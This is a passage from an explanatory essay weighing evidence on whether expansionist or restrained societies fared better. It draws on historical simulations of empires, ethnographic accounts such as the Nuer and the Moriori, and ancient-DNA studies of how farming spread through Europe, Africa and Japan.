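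A band of foragers also differs greatly from a state. In the simulation, a group's hostility depends on how many of its members dislike outsiders, whereas in a state a small ruling group may choose war while most people would rather trade. The winners send children to the losers' land but never build a larger polity, so the model cannot show whether expansionist states outgrow restrained ones. It is useful here mainly because it shows that selection can favor a wish to fight without that wish always prevailing, provided that peaceful groups have something to gain from each other.

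### Empires that grow until their warriors turn on each other

Other models of the Old World omit ultrasocial traits. Population is the main driver in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* (Bennett 2022). Farmers support a class of warriors, and a state annexes a region if it can bring 20 percent more warriors there than the current owner. Supplying an army becomes harder with distance, so every state eventually stops growing. Its warriors keep multiplying, and when they reach 85 percent of the number that some region can support, the state splits into two factions that fight a civil war. On the steppe, nomads acquire horse cavalry from 1000 BCE and extort tribute from nearby states, which respond by making their armies more efficient.

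Bennett's model explained 73 percent of the variance in where large states stood over the three thousand years. His earlier version, in *Repeated Demographic-Structural Crises Propel the Spread of Large-scale Agrarian States* (2016), explained 60 percent and produced no counterpart to the Roman, Persian or Tang empires. The new version did produce very large states, but only when it included the nomads. Bennett also tested whether gradual military progress could replace the nomads, by letting armies improve everywhere at a rate that depended on the total population. States then became fairly large but equally strong, so none could dominate, because a giant empire in this model requires an advantage that its rivals don't yet have.

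About 30 percent of the simulated states, including all of the largest empires, collapsed from within, and their neighbours annexed the rest. *Exploring Alternative Ancient Histories*, Bennett's summary for general readers, reports that very large empires lasted no longer before internal collapse than smaller ones, in both the simulation and the historical data. Here too, though, every state follows the same rules, and Bennett treats them all as equally competent. Their fates differ because of location, timing and luck, so his model doesn't compare expansionist states with restrained ones either.

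The model produces a few very large states in Europe after 500 CE instead of the many smaller ones that existed. Bennett concludes that his rules leave out something that set Europe apart from China.

### Terrain, farmland and a divided Europe

Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, propose geography as the missing factor. The hypothesis, which the geographer Jared Diamond made famous, is that mountains, forests and an indented coastline kept Europe divided. Critics had objected that China is more mountainous than Europe. To test the hypothesis, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. Each hexagon began as a separate polity in 1000 BCE, and the simulation advanced in five-year periods to 1500 CE.

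Conflict is more likely in fertile hexagons. Each side's chance of winning a war depends on the total farm output of its land, and rough, hot or cold terrain makes a war more likely to end without a winner. If one polity produces 60 units of food and its enemy produces 40, the first has a 60 percent chance of winning on easy ground. On very rugged ground, its chance falls to 20 percent and its enemy's to 13 percent, leaving a 67 percent chance that no land changes hands. The winner takes a single hexagon. Hexagons on a state's borders sometimes secede.

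Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues measured unity by summing the squares of each state's share of a region. The resulting index equals 1 when one state holds everything and is close to 0 when there are many small states. China passed 0.5 after about 300 periods, or around 500 CE, and was close to 1 by the end of the simulation, while Europe was still at about 0.2. Qin had already unified the Chinese states in 221 BCE, but the researchers point out that much of the south remained outside Chinese control for centuries afterwards.

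China's mountains are mostly in the south and west, leaving the large, fertile North China Plain intact. Europe's mountains separate several regions of similar size, each of which could support its own state. In the simulations, either terrain or the distribution of farmland alone was enough to make China unify first. The two regions unified at a similar pace only when the researchers removed both differences. The result also held when polities attacked whichever neighbour offered the highest expected gain, so it depends less on how polities choose targets than the 2013 model's results do.

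In these simulations, a conqueror regularly emerges in or near the North China Plain, though it follows the same rules as the polities it absorbs. It wins because its land is fertile and easy to cross, not because it is more expansionist than the others, much like the plants in Brandon's example, which are identical but grow on unequal soil.

One of the extensions bears more closely on orientation. Some historians have argued that the Roman Republic was exceptionally bellicose, so the researchers gave Rome a military advantage, but nothing like the Roman Empire appeared. Making the land around the Mediterranean more productive produced slightly larger states. Combining the two changes produced larger Mediterranean empires, but these did not regularly extend beyond the Alps. This suggests that a taste for war was not enough by itself. The evidence is indirect, however, because the simulated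 Rome was better at winning wars, while a bellicose state might start more wars without being any better at winning them.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues left out alliances, mainly because modelling strategic behaviour would have required too much computing power. They expect that alliances against the strongest state would have made Europe even harder to unify, and that weak states in China would have sided with the dominant power because there was no rival centre to join. This is plausible, but they did not simulate it.

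### What a good fit can establish

A close match shows that a simulation's rules could have produced the historical pattern, but not that they did, because quite different rules can produce similar maps. Turchin and colleagues got their match from a model in which institutions spread through war, whereas Bennett got a somewhat better fit from population growth and civil war. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reproduced the contrast between China and Europe without either mechanism, and adding the steppe to their model changed little. They were explaining a different pattern from Turchin's, so the steppe may still matter for where the earliest empires arose.

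A model's fit is also less impressive if the researchers used the same data to choose its parameters. Madge and colleagues report that the 2013 parameters came partly from a search for the values that best matched the historical record. Turchin and colleagues answer that only four of their 12 parameters have a substantial effect, compared with 7,941 data points, and that the model still explains about half the variance or more across a broad range of parameter values. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that they could have fitted anything. But the data points are far from independent, since a single empire can cover hundreds of neighbouring squares for centuries. The number of independent observations is probably closer to the number of large empires.

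This problem is worse in Bennett's model. He set the dates when cavalry, camel transport and new farmland became available, and adjusted some other settings to match the historical record. For example, simulated nomadic tribes unite once the states within their reach have about six million people. He chose that figure because it produced the first confederation at the right time, so the timing can't also count as a successful prediction.

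Data not used to tune the model provide a better test. Madge and colleagues compared the 2013 model with records of city populations and found that it explained between half and three-quarters of the variance. This is encouraging, but people and large states both tend to concentrate on good farmland, so some agreement was likely anyway. The model was worse at predicting where battles took place. The match was poor across the Old World, and even in Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, where the records are better, the model typically explained only 10 to 40 percent of the variance. This is a significant weakness in a theory in which war drives everything else, although the battle records come from Wikipedia and are uneven.

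Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues avoided much of the tuning problem by taking several of their main settings from outside sources, such as a military historian's estimates of how much rough terrain helps a defender. The same model failed on other continents. It produced several large states in sub-Saharan Africa and placed the empires of the Americas in Argentina and the eastern United States instead of Mexico and Peru. The match improved after they delayed state formation in Africa, lowered farm output in hot regions, and allowed for the slow spread of maize and the use of seabird droppings as fertiliser in Peru. Historians had already proposed these explanations, but the researchers added them after seeing the errors, so the improved match is weak confirmation.

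The maps limit what even a perfectly fitting simulation could show about success. Imperial density counts only large states, so it does not distinguish a small polity that stayed rich and independent for a thousand years from a region of warring villages. It also gives a province held by five short-lived empires in succession the same score as one held by a single empire throughout.

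## Records of war and displacement among small societies

Most of the polities that have ever existed were bands, clans and villages, which maps of large states leave out. Anthropologists and historians have recorded how some of them fought, absorbed or avoided one another. These records include peoples who rarely or never went to war, whom the simulations could not represent.

### Clans that disappeared in New Guinea

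In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) asked whether real groups die out often enough for selection between groups to matter. They used ethnographers' accounts of New Guinea, where neighbouring clans often fought. One of their strongest cases was the Mae Enga, a highland farming people. The anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt had estimated that 35 percent of Mae Enga men died of war-related causes.

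Extinction here means that a clan ceased to exist as a group, even if most of its members survived. In the typical case, according to Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle*, a clan lost a war with a neighbour and its members scattered to clans where they had relatives. About 18 percent of Mae Enga clans disappeared in each 25-year generation. Among the New Guinea peoples in the study, the rate ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 percent, with a median of 16.7 percent. At the median rate, a clan would have a 48 percent chance of lasting a century, compared with 94 percent at the lowest rate and 22 percent at the highest.

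Soltis and colleagues estimated from these rates that a custom that helps groups would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups in a region. To see why it would take so long, suppose that 10 percent of clans with a useful custom die out in each generation, compared with 20 percent of clans without it, and that the surviving clans split to fill the empty land. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then grows by an eighth per generation (0.9/0.8 = 1.125). At that rate, the custom would take about 37 generations, or more than 900 years, to spread from a tenth of all clans to nine-tenths. A preference for conquest would have to persist in the same clans and their offshoots for about as long, unless outsiders copied it.

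No one knows whether warlike clans had any such advantage. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, acknowledge that the New Guinea cases contain little information about the winners' customs. A clan that started many wars may have been as likely to disappear as one that started none.

Defeated people also took their customs with them when they fled. Richerson and colleagues expect refugees, like other migrants, to adopt the ways of their hosts. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* is more sceptical, because people seem to evaluate norms and reshape them for their own benefit. But refugees who depend on their hosts for land have selfish reasons to fit in, so the defeated clan's customs could disappear under either view.

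New Guinea also shows that constant war need not create large polities. Clans there went extinct at a high rate, yet there was very little expansion. Farming is almost as old there as in the Fertile Crescent, but the island still has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests that one people seldom replaced another. Turchin's explanation is that clans mostly fought other clans that spoke their own language, and that mountains and dense forest kept conflicts local. Readers of his article suggested other obstacles, including a small population and root crops, which are harder for a ruler to tax than stored grain.

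### The Nuer and the Dinka

The Nuer, a cattle-keeping people in what is now South Sudan, increased their territory fourfold between about 1820 and 1890, largely by taking land from the Dinka, who also kept cattle, as Kelly recounts in *Nuer Conquest* (1985). The anthropologist Evans-Pritchard, who studied the Nuer in the 1930s, put their number at around 300,000. About 180,000 lived east of the Nile, the direction in which they had expanded.

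The Nuer and the Dinka started out so alike that the case comes unusually close to the common-garden comparison. Schneider, in a review of *The Nuer Conquest*, describes the Nuer as a culturally similar offshoot of the Dinka. Kelly looked to bridewealth, the cattle a groom's family gives to the bride's, to explain the difference between them. Nuer marriage customs required families to keep large herds, which needed more pasture. The customs also helped hold together larger tribes than the Dinka had, so the Nuer could bring more men to a fight.

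Kelly's argument depends on quantities such as the number of cattle a family needed for its sons' marriages. *Ecology and Conquest* (1990), a critique in the journal *Ethnology*, compared the values his model predicts with the available data. But nobody counted herds in 1820, and anthropologists recorded Nuer marriage payments only after the expansion ended. Conquest may itself have changed those payments by bringing in captured cattle.

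Nuer tribes grew partly through conquest, because many defeated Dinka lineages joined them. Evans-Pritchard found some of the smallest Nuer tribes, with only a few hundred people, west of the Nile, in the area from which the Nuer had expanded. This fits the idea that conquest helped make tribes large, although an early advantage in numbers could still have started the expansion.

The Nuer may have defeated the Dinka because they were keener on conquest, because they could raise larger forces, or because their bridewealth customs created a demand for cattle and pasture. The Dinka also raided for cattle, so it is hard to show that the Nuer were keener. Larger forces are the most likely explanation, since a need for pasture would explain the attacks but not the victories. But if Kelly is right, bridewealth produced both the demand and the larger forces. A custom that gives people a lasting need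 for their neighbours' land amounts to an expansionist orientation, even if nobody values conquest for its own sake. The Nuer had both this orientation and larger forces, so their case alone can't separate the effects of the two.

### The Moriori and Nunuku's Law

The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of mainland New Zealand. Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, traces their law of peace to an ancestor, Nunuku-whenua, who had seen bloody fighting between the islands' people and later arrivals. He permanently banned murder and cannibalism. The law held for centuries, during which the Moriori had almost no contact with outsiders. Even after a British ship arrived in 1791, they lived in relative peace with the European and Māori sailors who settled among them.

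In November and December 1835, the ship *Rodney* carried several hundred members of two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, from Wellington in two voyages. The tribes had lost their home in Taranaki, on the west coast of the North Island, during the Musket Wars, in which tribes armed with European guns drove out many of their rivals. The Taranaki tribes retreated, as a threatened tribe may do in Schmookler's parable, and then became aggressors.

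About 1,000 Moriori men met to decide what to do. The younger men wanted to fight, arguing that the Moriori outnumbered the newcomers two to one. Te Ara reports that the elders replied that Nunuku's Law was a covenant with their gods, and their view prevailed. The invaders then walked across the islands to claim the land. According to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*, they killed roughly one in every five or six Moriori and enslaved the rest. The Moriori were later proud that they had not killed any Māori.

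*Moriori genocide* gives the Moriori population in 1835 as about 1,700. By 1862 it had fallen to 101. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863. The Māori invaders killed around 300 people at the start, about a fifth of those deaths. The others died in later killings, in slavery, from despair or from introduced diseases. Epidemics of influenza and measles in 1838 and 1840 also killed Māori, so the Moriori would probably have suffered heavy losses even without an invasion, though slavery must have made them worse.

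The Moriori case is strong evidence that refusing to resist can be disastrous, but weaker evidence against restraint in general. A polity can forgo conquest and still defend itself, as Switzerland has, whereas Nunuku's Law forbade killing even in self-defence. The Moriori outnumbered the invaders, but the invaders had muskets and recent experience of war, so it is also unclear whether fighting would have saved the Moriori.

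Judged by survival, the law served the Moriori well for centuries and then failed within weeks. They lost their independence and most of their people, but their descendants remain and signed a settlement of their historical claims with the New Zealand government in 2020. The settlement took legal effect in 2022, as the National Indigenous Times reported in *Pacific cultures*.

### Why some societies had no war

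Peaceful small societies are of limited use for testing the strong claim, because many had nobody within reach to fight or no chance of winning. *The evolution of peace* (Glowacki 2024) identifies isolation and subordination as the two main explanations for the absence of war among them. In Polynesia before European contact, the most peaceful societies had fewer than 1,000 people and lived more than 100 kilometres from their nearest neighbours. The Copper Inuit of Arctic Canada, another standard example, were separated from the next group by 500 miles of barren coast. Inuit with close neighbours often fought lethal wars with them.

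The Semai, a forest people of Malaysia, were subordinate to the stronger farming peoples around them and feared their attacks. Many Semai thought that fighting back would only get them hurt again. One man told the anthropologist Robert Dentan, "If we had weapons, we'd drive the Malays off our land". In the past, the Semai did resist by force when conditions favoured them, although ethnographers have often presented them as a people whose view of the world has no place for violence.

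The Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of the Congo forest and several other well-known small societies live among more powerful neighbours. Such groups often retreated into forests or mountains that others found hard to reach or did not want. Their retreat reflects weakness more than restraint, and although it helped them survive as peoples, it usually left them with less land and little influence.

### When raiding helps the raider and hurts the group

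Glowacki also describes how war works in societies without chiefs or armies. A few men, usually young, persuade others to join a raid. They ambush one or two people and go home within hours or days. Raiders rarely die, because they choose the time and place. Waorani raiders in Ecuador were afraid before an attack, although nobody could remember a victim ever killing a raider. A successful raider may gain status, plunder or captives. In the few societies where researchers have measured the effects, warriors mostly seem to have had better chances of marrying and having children, though the Waorani may be an exception.

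Raiding harms the raider's whole group, and the winners often take no territory. The other side may take revenge on anyone in the group, trade between the two sides shrinks, and people abandon good land along the border because it's too dangerous to use.

This reverses the incentives in Choi and Bowles's simulation, where fighting was bad for the fighter and good for the group. If raiding is good for the raider but bad for the group, selection within groups favours it while selection between groups works against it. Warlike behaviour could then be common without making any polity more successful, so frequent war in a small society is poor evidence that war helped that society expand. Whether fighting benefits the fighter probably depends on the type of fighting, since attackers run a much greater risk in a pitched battle than in an ambush.

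In Glowacki's account, a single raider can start a cycle of revenge that everyone else would rather avoid. *Experimental evidence suggests intergroup relations are by default neutral rather than aggressive* (2024), a commentary on his article, objects that he leaves out the option of doing nothing, which people in experiments prefer to either attacking outsiders or cooperating with them. This is a fair objection to any claim that groups are constantly hostile, but a lone raider's attack can lead to war even if hundreds of others would have done nothing.

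### Alliances between groups

Some groups that could have fought built lasting peace instead. Glowacki argues that this requires benefits from contact, shared rules against violence, and ways to settle disputes before they spread. When both sides have such rules, people can treat an attack as one person's crime rather than an act of war by their whole group. In the Solomon Islands, neighbours otherwise inclined to fight kept long truces because each wanted the other's goods. The kula ring, a ceremonial exchange that links islands off eastern New Guinea, helped maintain peace in a similar way.

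Peace between groups can also increase their capacity for war against others. The Shoshone of the western United States kept peace among themselves over a huge area, so families could travel long distances to wherever food was plentiful. They could also assemble war parties of several hundred men to fight the Blackfeet for bison-hunting grounds. The Shoshone and related peoples had earlier spread across the Great Basin, a dry region between the Rocky Mountains and the Sierra Nevada. Richerson and colleagues report that these peoples displaced societies that were probably more complex but less well adapted to the sparse country. Efficiency in getting food may have mattered more to that expansion than eagerness for war.

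Groups seem to cooperate more easily when they share customs. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, questioned 759 people from nine clans of four herding peoples in Kenya and found them more willing to cooperate with members of other groups whose norms resembled their own. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia*, a review of friendly relations between groups, cites this result to support a prediction of cultural group selection theory, that war is more likely between neighbours who differ culturally. The New Guinea clans are an exception, since they fought mostly within their own language groups.

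Alliance is probably the best evidence for restraint among small societies, because allied groups gained trade and help in bad years without retreating from their neighbours. Glowacki counts a relationship as peaceful only if it isn't enforced by the threat of violence. Deminchuk (2024) replied that peace and groups are both hard to define. The choice of definition matters here because a polity that conquers nobody but deters attack with a strong army is restrained, yet its relations with its neighbours might not count as peace under Glowacki's definition.

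Circumstances may also explain why some groups stayed at peace. In a study of 10,000 years in the central Andes, McCool, Wilson and colleagues (2025) found that peaceful relations were more likely when the climate was stable and population pressure was low. If good conditions make people both peaceful and prosperous, a comparison of peaceful and warlike societies will overstate how much restraint helped.

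### What colonial contact did to the record

Outsiders changed many of these societies before anyone described them, and the changes distort the record in both directions. European muskets helped drive the Taranaki tribes from their homes, and a European ship carried them to the Chathams. Without the muskets and the ship, the Moriori might have kept their law and their islands for much longer. Someone who knew only what happened after 1835 would conclude that Moriori restraint could never have lasted.

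Colonial governments also stopped wars partway through. British rule eventually prevented the Nuer from taking more Dinka land, so it's impossible to know whether the Nuer would have kept expanding, or whether the Dinka would have united against them or copied their methods. In highland New Guinea, ethnographers often had to reconstruct earlier wars from the memories of survivors. Descendants of a scattered clan may not have mentioned it, especially if they had since joined the clan that took them in, so true extinction rates could be higher than the recorded ones.

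The hunter-gatherers whom anthropologists could study were disproportionately peoples who had already lost their best land to farmers, herders or colonists. They may have been peaceful because they had been defeated, and poor because of the land they were left with. Neither trait is good evidence of how restrained foragers fared when most of their neighbours were also foragers.

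## Ancient DNA and archaeology of the spread of farming

Hunter-gatherers lost most of the world's good land to farmers long before written records. In Europe the change began around 6500 BCE and took about 2,500 years. For much of the twentieth century, archaeologists disagreed about whether farmers had moved in with their crops and animals or foragers had learned to farm from their neighbours. The answer bears on the strong claim because migrating farmers may have pushed foragers out by force or by numbers, whereas foragers who took up farming themselves would not have been displaced.

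### What ancient DNA can distinguish

Europe's first farmers came from western Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, and differed genetically from the foragers already living in Europe. Geneticists can therefore estimate how much of a person's ancestry came from each population. Skeletons from early farming villages should contain mostly Anatolian DNA if farmers migrated, and mostly local DNA if foragers learned to farm. Geneticists can also tell whether more men or more women migrated by comparing DNA inherited only from mothers with DNA that men inherit only from their fathers.

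The review *The genomic footprints of migration* points out that this method can miss migrants who resembled the locals or left no children. Ancestry also doesn't reveal motives. Foragers who died in a massacre, starved after losing a river valley, or simply had fewer children than their neighbours would all leave the same gap in later genomes.

LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, estimated how many foragers took up farming. They simulated farmers spreading across Europe and compared the results with the genomes of 618 people who lived between 8,500 and 5,000 years ago. Anatolian ancestry in those genomes fell by about 7.6 percentage points for every 1,000 kilometres from the origin of farming. The simulations matched this gentle decline best when only one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each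 year.

The rate has to be low because even a little recruitment accumulates as recruits' children join the next stage of the advance. Suppose newly converted foragers make up 1 percent of the frontier population at every 100-kilometre step. After 3,000 kilometres, the farmers at the front would still have 74 percent Anatolian ancestry (0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times). If converts made up 5 percent at each step, they would have only 21 percent. For the same reason, LaPolice and colleagues warn against assuming that ideas travelled without people wherever ancestry changed little. Population growth among farmers can drive an expansion even if most of those farmers eventually descend from converts.

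### The wave of advance

In the early 1970s, Albert Ammerman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza borrowed a formula from population biology to predict how fast farmers would spread if they did nothing but raise families and move short distances:

speed = 2 × √(growth rate × mobility)

The growth rate is how fast farmers multiply while land is plentiful. Mobility reflects how far people settle from where they were born, and its unit is square kilometres per year because the calculation uses squared distances. With growth of 3 percent a year and mobility of 10 square kilometres a year, the result is:

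2 × √(0.03 × 10) = 2 × 0.55 = 1.1 kilometres per year

*Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) used radiocarbon dates from 735 early farming sites and found that farming advanced 0.6 to 1.3 kilometres a year. That is similar to the rate expected if people typically settled about 36 kilometres from their birthplace and a generation lasted 32 years.

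The formula has no term for a wish to expand. Farmers' children move in all directions, but those who move back towards the old villages find the land full, while those who move outwards find room for large families. The frontier therefore advances even if nobody intends it to. But the formula would give the same speed if farmers drove foragers away by force, so the match shows only that farming could have spread at that speed without expansionist intent.

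Different combinations of growth and mobility can also produce the same speed. *Multiple Sources of the European Neolithic* assumes growth of 2 percent and needs mobility of 12.5 square kilometres a year to match the observed rate of about 1 kilometre a year. The better test uses figures independent of the European sites. Pinhasi and colleagues took growth and mobility from anthropological studies and allowed for the years that children spend at home before moving, which slows the wave. Their predicted speed of 0.6 to 1.1 kilometres a year includes the observed rate, so the explanation remains plausible.

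The speed at which farming spread is a poor guide to whether people or ideas were moving. Fort (2015), in *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition*, mapped this speed across Europe and inferred that foragers had learned to farm wherever the speed fell below about 0.66 kilometres a year, as in the Alps and northern Europe. Ancient DNA has since shown that migrants brought farming to southern Scandinavia, one of the slow regions. Lower population growth among Scandinavian farmers, proposed in *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion*, better explains the slow advance there.

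Some moves were probably more deliberate than the simple formula implies. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, simulated the spread of farming from Anatolia into central Europe and compared the results with 67 high-quality ancient genomes. In the simulations that best matched the genomes, about 2 percent of farmers' moves averaged some 800 kilometres. These migrants were presumably looking for new land, though they may have wanted places where nobody would resist them.

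### How much ancestry farmers replaced

According to *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026), the descendants of Anatolian farmers replaced 70 to 100 percent of local ancestry in most of Europe between 6500 and 4000 BCE. The first farmers of central Europe, whom archaeologists call the Linear Pottery culture, mixed little with foragers. *Social and genetic diversity in first farmers of central Europe* (Gelabert, Bickle and colleagues, 2024) found an average of 4.5 percent forager ancestry at sites in Austria and Slovakia, and 11 percent among related farmers in eastern Hungary.

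Forager ancestry later increased again. Tsoupas and colleagues estimate that mixing became more common in each place for about 70 generations, or 1,750 years, after farmers arrived, so foragers were still living nearby long after the frontier had passed. The data are compatible with anything from 50 to 3,400 years, however. In the north-western part of the route, the simulations fitted best when farmers competed with foragers only about a fifth as strongly as foragers competed with one another. The researchers assumed full competition further south-east, so their evidence for peaceful coexistence covers only the north-western part.

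Foragers held out longest where the land did not suit farming. In the wetlands and river valleys of the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany, Olalde and colleagues found people with about 50 percent forager ancestry some 3,000 years after levels that high had disappeared from most of Europe. These people grew some crops but relied mainly on hunting, fishing and gathering. All 43 early and middle Neolithic men in the study had male lineages typical of foragers, while 50 of 71 maternal lineages came from farmers. The most likely explanation is that forager communities took in farmer women, who may have brought knowledge of farming with them.

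Fraser, Sanchez-Quinto and colleagues (2026) report in *Ancestry, admixture, and pathogens in contemporaneous Neolithic farmers and foragers* that farmers and foragers shared the Baltic island of Gotland for more than 500 years, and that only the foragers' seal-hunting and fishing culture remained after about 2700 BCE. Farming was therefore not always the more successful way of life around the Baltic. A coast rich in fish and seals could support more foragers than inland forests could.

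The wetland communities of the Rhine and Meuse remained a distinct population after the first farmers arrived, but they too were eventually largely replaced. After about 2500 BCE, people with ancestry from Eurasian steppe herders replaced 82 to 87 percent of the local ancestry. Their descendants then crossed to Britain, where they replaced 90 to 100 percent of the earlier farmers' ancestry.

### Africa and Japan

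Migrating farmers replaced most of the earlier population in other parts of the world too. Speakers of early Bantu languages began to spread from the Nigeria-Cameroon border region 4,000 to 5,000 years ago and reached South Africa roughly 3,000 years later. In Malawi, their ancestry almost entirely replaced that of the earlier foragers. Further south they mixed more, and some Bantu-speaking peoples in South Africa today get around a fifth of their ancestry from earlier foragers and herders.

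In Japan, migrants from the Korean peninsula brought rice farming to the island of Kyushu early in the first millennium BCE, and it reached the far north of the main island, Honshu, within about 600 years. Most Japanese people today have only 10 to 20 percent of their ancestry from the Jomon, the foragers who had lived there for more than 10,000 years. The rest comes from newcomers, but not all from the early rice farmers, because more migrants arrived after about 300 CE, when farming was already well established. The replacement therefore took more than a thousand years. The Ainu of Hokkaido, north of the main rice-growing area, still have mostly Jomon ancestry.

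In southern Africa, by contrast, livestock herding spread before Bantu-speaking farmers arrived, mainly because local foragers learned it. *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition* gives a speed of 1.4 to 3.3 kilometres a year, faster than farming spread in Europe. This fits the theory that a practice can spread faster by imitation than by population replacement, and it shows that a new way of getting food can take over a region without its first users displacing everyone else.

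These cases differ in climate, crops and technology, but in all of them the newcomers' share of ancestry varied with how well the land suited their way of life. Differences in food production explain this more easily than differences in aggression. But much of the African evidence comes from the DNA of living people, and later migrations may have altered the pattern.

### Massacres among farmers

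Early farming societies in northwestern Europe were violent. Fibiger, Ahlström and colleagues (2023), in *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe*, collected data on the skulls of 2,363 people from six regions. About a tenth had skull injuries, and about 3 percent had unhealed wounds that probably killed them. A rough estimate of the skull injury rate among earlier European foragers is 2.3 percent, but many of their skulls are missing or in fragments, so the rates for farmers and foragers are not strictly comparable. Fibiger and colleagues still think violence increased with farming, because injuries are also more common among British farmers whose bones are about as badly preserved as the foragers'.

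The best-known massacre sites belong to the Linear Pottery culture. At Talheim and Schöneck-Kilianstädten in Germany, and at Schletz in Austria, attackers killed men, women and children, and seem to have wiped out whole settlements. Young women are scarce among the dead at all three sites, probably because the attackers took them captive. At Halberstadt, also in Germany, the victims were nearly all men from elsewhere. *Early Neolithic executions indicated by clustered cranial trauma in the mass grave* concludes that they were executed with blows to the back of the head.

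The violence at Schletz was probably more than a village feud. Archaeologists have found the remains of at least 67 people in the site's ditch, and about 80 percent of the ditch is still unexcavated. Gelabert and colleagues tested the DNA of 69 of the dead and found that only four had a first cousin or closer relative among the others. They suggest that people from a wide area may have gathered there in a time of danger. But *Large-scale violence in Late Neolithic Western Europe based on expanded skeletal evidence* notes that bodies at similar sites may have accumulated through rituals, so a single attack may not account for all the dead.

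These killings are weak evidence that farmers conquered the foragers. Both victims and attackers seem to have been farmers, and the killings cluster just before 5000 BCE, about five centuries after farming reached central Europe, when it had already spread across the region. The violence may have resulted from that spread, since denser settlement left people with more property to defend and fewer places to move to.

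Farmers may have killed foragers even though no similar mass graves of foragers have been found. Foragers lived in small, mobile groups and left few cemeteries, and Fibiger and colleagues cite a study of nineteenth-century arrow wounds in which only a third hit bone. A raid that killed six people at a forest camp would probably leave no archaeological evidence.

Mixed ancestry is equally ambiguous evidence of peace. The farmer women who joined communities along the Rhine and Meuse may have married into them willingly, but the absence of young women among the dead at the massacre sites suggests that raiders also took captives. Their children's DNA would look the same in either case. The low rate of mixing elsewhere is also ambiguous evidence of conflict, because neighbouring groups may avoid intermarriage without fighting.

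### Collapse and plague

Farming populations did not grow steadily after they arrived. The number of radiocarbon dates from central Europe falls sharply around 5000 BCE, which suggests a population collapse at about the time of the massacres. These counts are an imperfect measure because they also depend on how people built their houses and where archaeologists have dug. If the collapse was real, the growth of 3 percent a year in the wave-of-advance formula was typical only of a frontier with empty land. At that rate a population doubles every 23 years, which no farming society could keep up for long.

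Disease may explain a later decline. The oldest known strain of plague comes from a hunter and fisher who lived in Latvia between 3350 and 3100 BCE, and geneticists have found repeated outbreaks in a Swedish farming community from roughly the same period. Fraser and colleagues found plague bacteria on Gotland in farmers, foragers and a man who lived there several centuries later. Bacterial DNA shows that people were infected but not how many died of plague.

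Plague is unlikely to explain the original spread of farming, which was nearly complete in Europe before the date of the oldest known strain. It also didn't obviously favour one group on Gotland, unlike the epidemics in the Americas after 1492, which hit the indigenous population far harder than the Europeans. Plague may have mattered more when people with steppe ancestry moved west after 3000 BCE. In Britain, both the newcomers and the people they replaced knew how to farm, so a difference in food supply is a less likely cause of the near-total replacement. An expansionist orientation could have played a larger part there, but so could plague, and ancestry alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

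### Less healthy but more numerous

LaPolice and colleagues note that researchers have linked the adoption of farming to poorer nutrition and more infectious disease. Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

A population in poor health can still grow quickly if its women have enough children. Foragers had to carry small children from camp to camp, which encouraged them to space births widely. Settled farmers could have larger families. Suppose forager women have four children each and half survive to adulthood, while farmer women have six and 45 percent survive. The farmers' children are more likely to die young, but each farmer woman has an average of 2.7 children who reach adulthood instead of two, so the farming population grows by 35 percent each generation while the forager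 population stays the same size.

The health evidence is less certain than it looks because childhood hunger takes time to mark the bones. Children who died quickly may show no signs of it, so some of the damage in farmers' skeletons may reflect better survival. Individual families may also have had good reasons to farm, such as storing food for the winter, even if the long-term result was a more crowded and disease-ridden world.

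If farmers were less healthy, their spread supports the part of Schmookler's argument that says competition between groups can spread a way of life that leaves its members worse off. A group that grows and survives need not become more prosperous per head. But the farmers' advantage came from population density, which is a form of capacity. Tsoupas and colleagues estimate that farmers had about five times the foragers' effective population, a genetic measure based on how many people have children.

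Farmers may still have had an expansionist orientation in the sense that the Nuer did. If custom gave the family's land to one son and left his brothers to find their own, each generation would need new fields, regardless of how people felt about their neighbours. But the new land was not always occupied. Olalde and colleagues note that when farmers settled the sandy uplands of the north-eastern Netherlands around 3500 BCE, they moved into areas where archaeologists have found no trace of earlier inhabitants.

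Farmers so outnumbered foragers that contests between them can't show whether aggression itself was an advantage. Contests between farming villages of similar size would be a better test, and the massacres of the late Linear Pottery period may have been such contests. But nobody knows whether the attackers' villages did better afterwards than villages that attacked no one, and by about 4900 BCE the Linear Pottery culture had disappeared.

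## Statistics on the growth, lifespan and death of states

Written records make states easier to count than farming villages. Several teams have listed hundreds of past states with their dates, sizes and institutions, and used statistics to find out what made them grow and how long they lasted. The lists contain far more cases than a historian could compare by hand. Their main weakness for testing the strong claim is that they record states' institutions and sizes but rarely their aims.

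### Seventeen possible causes of growth

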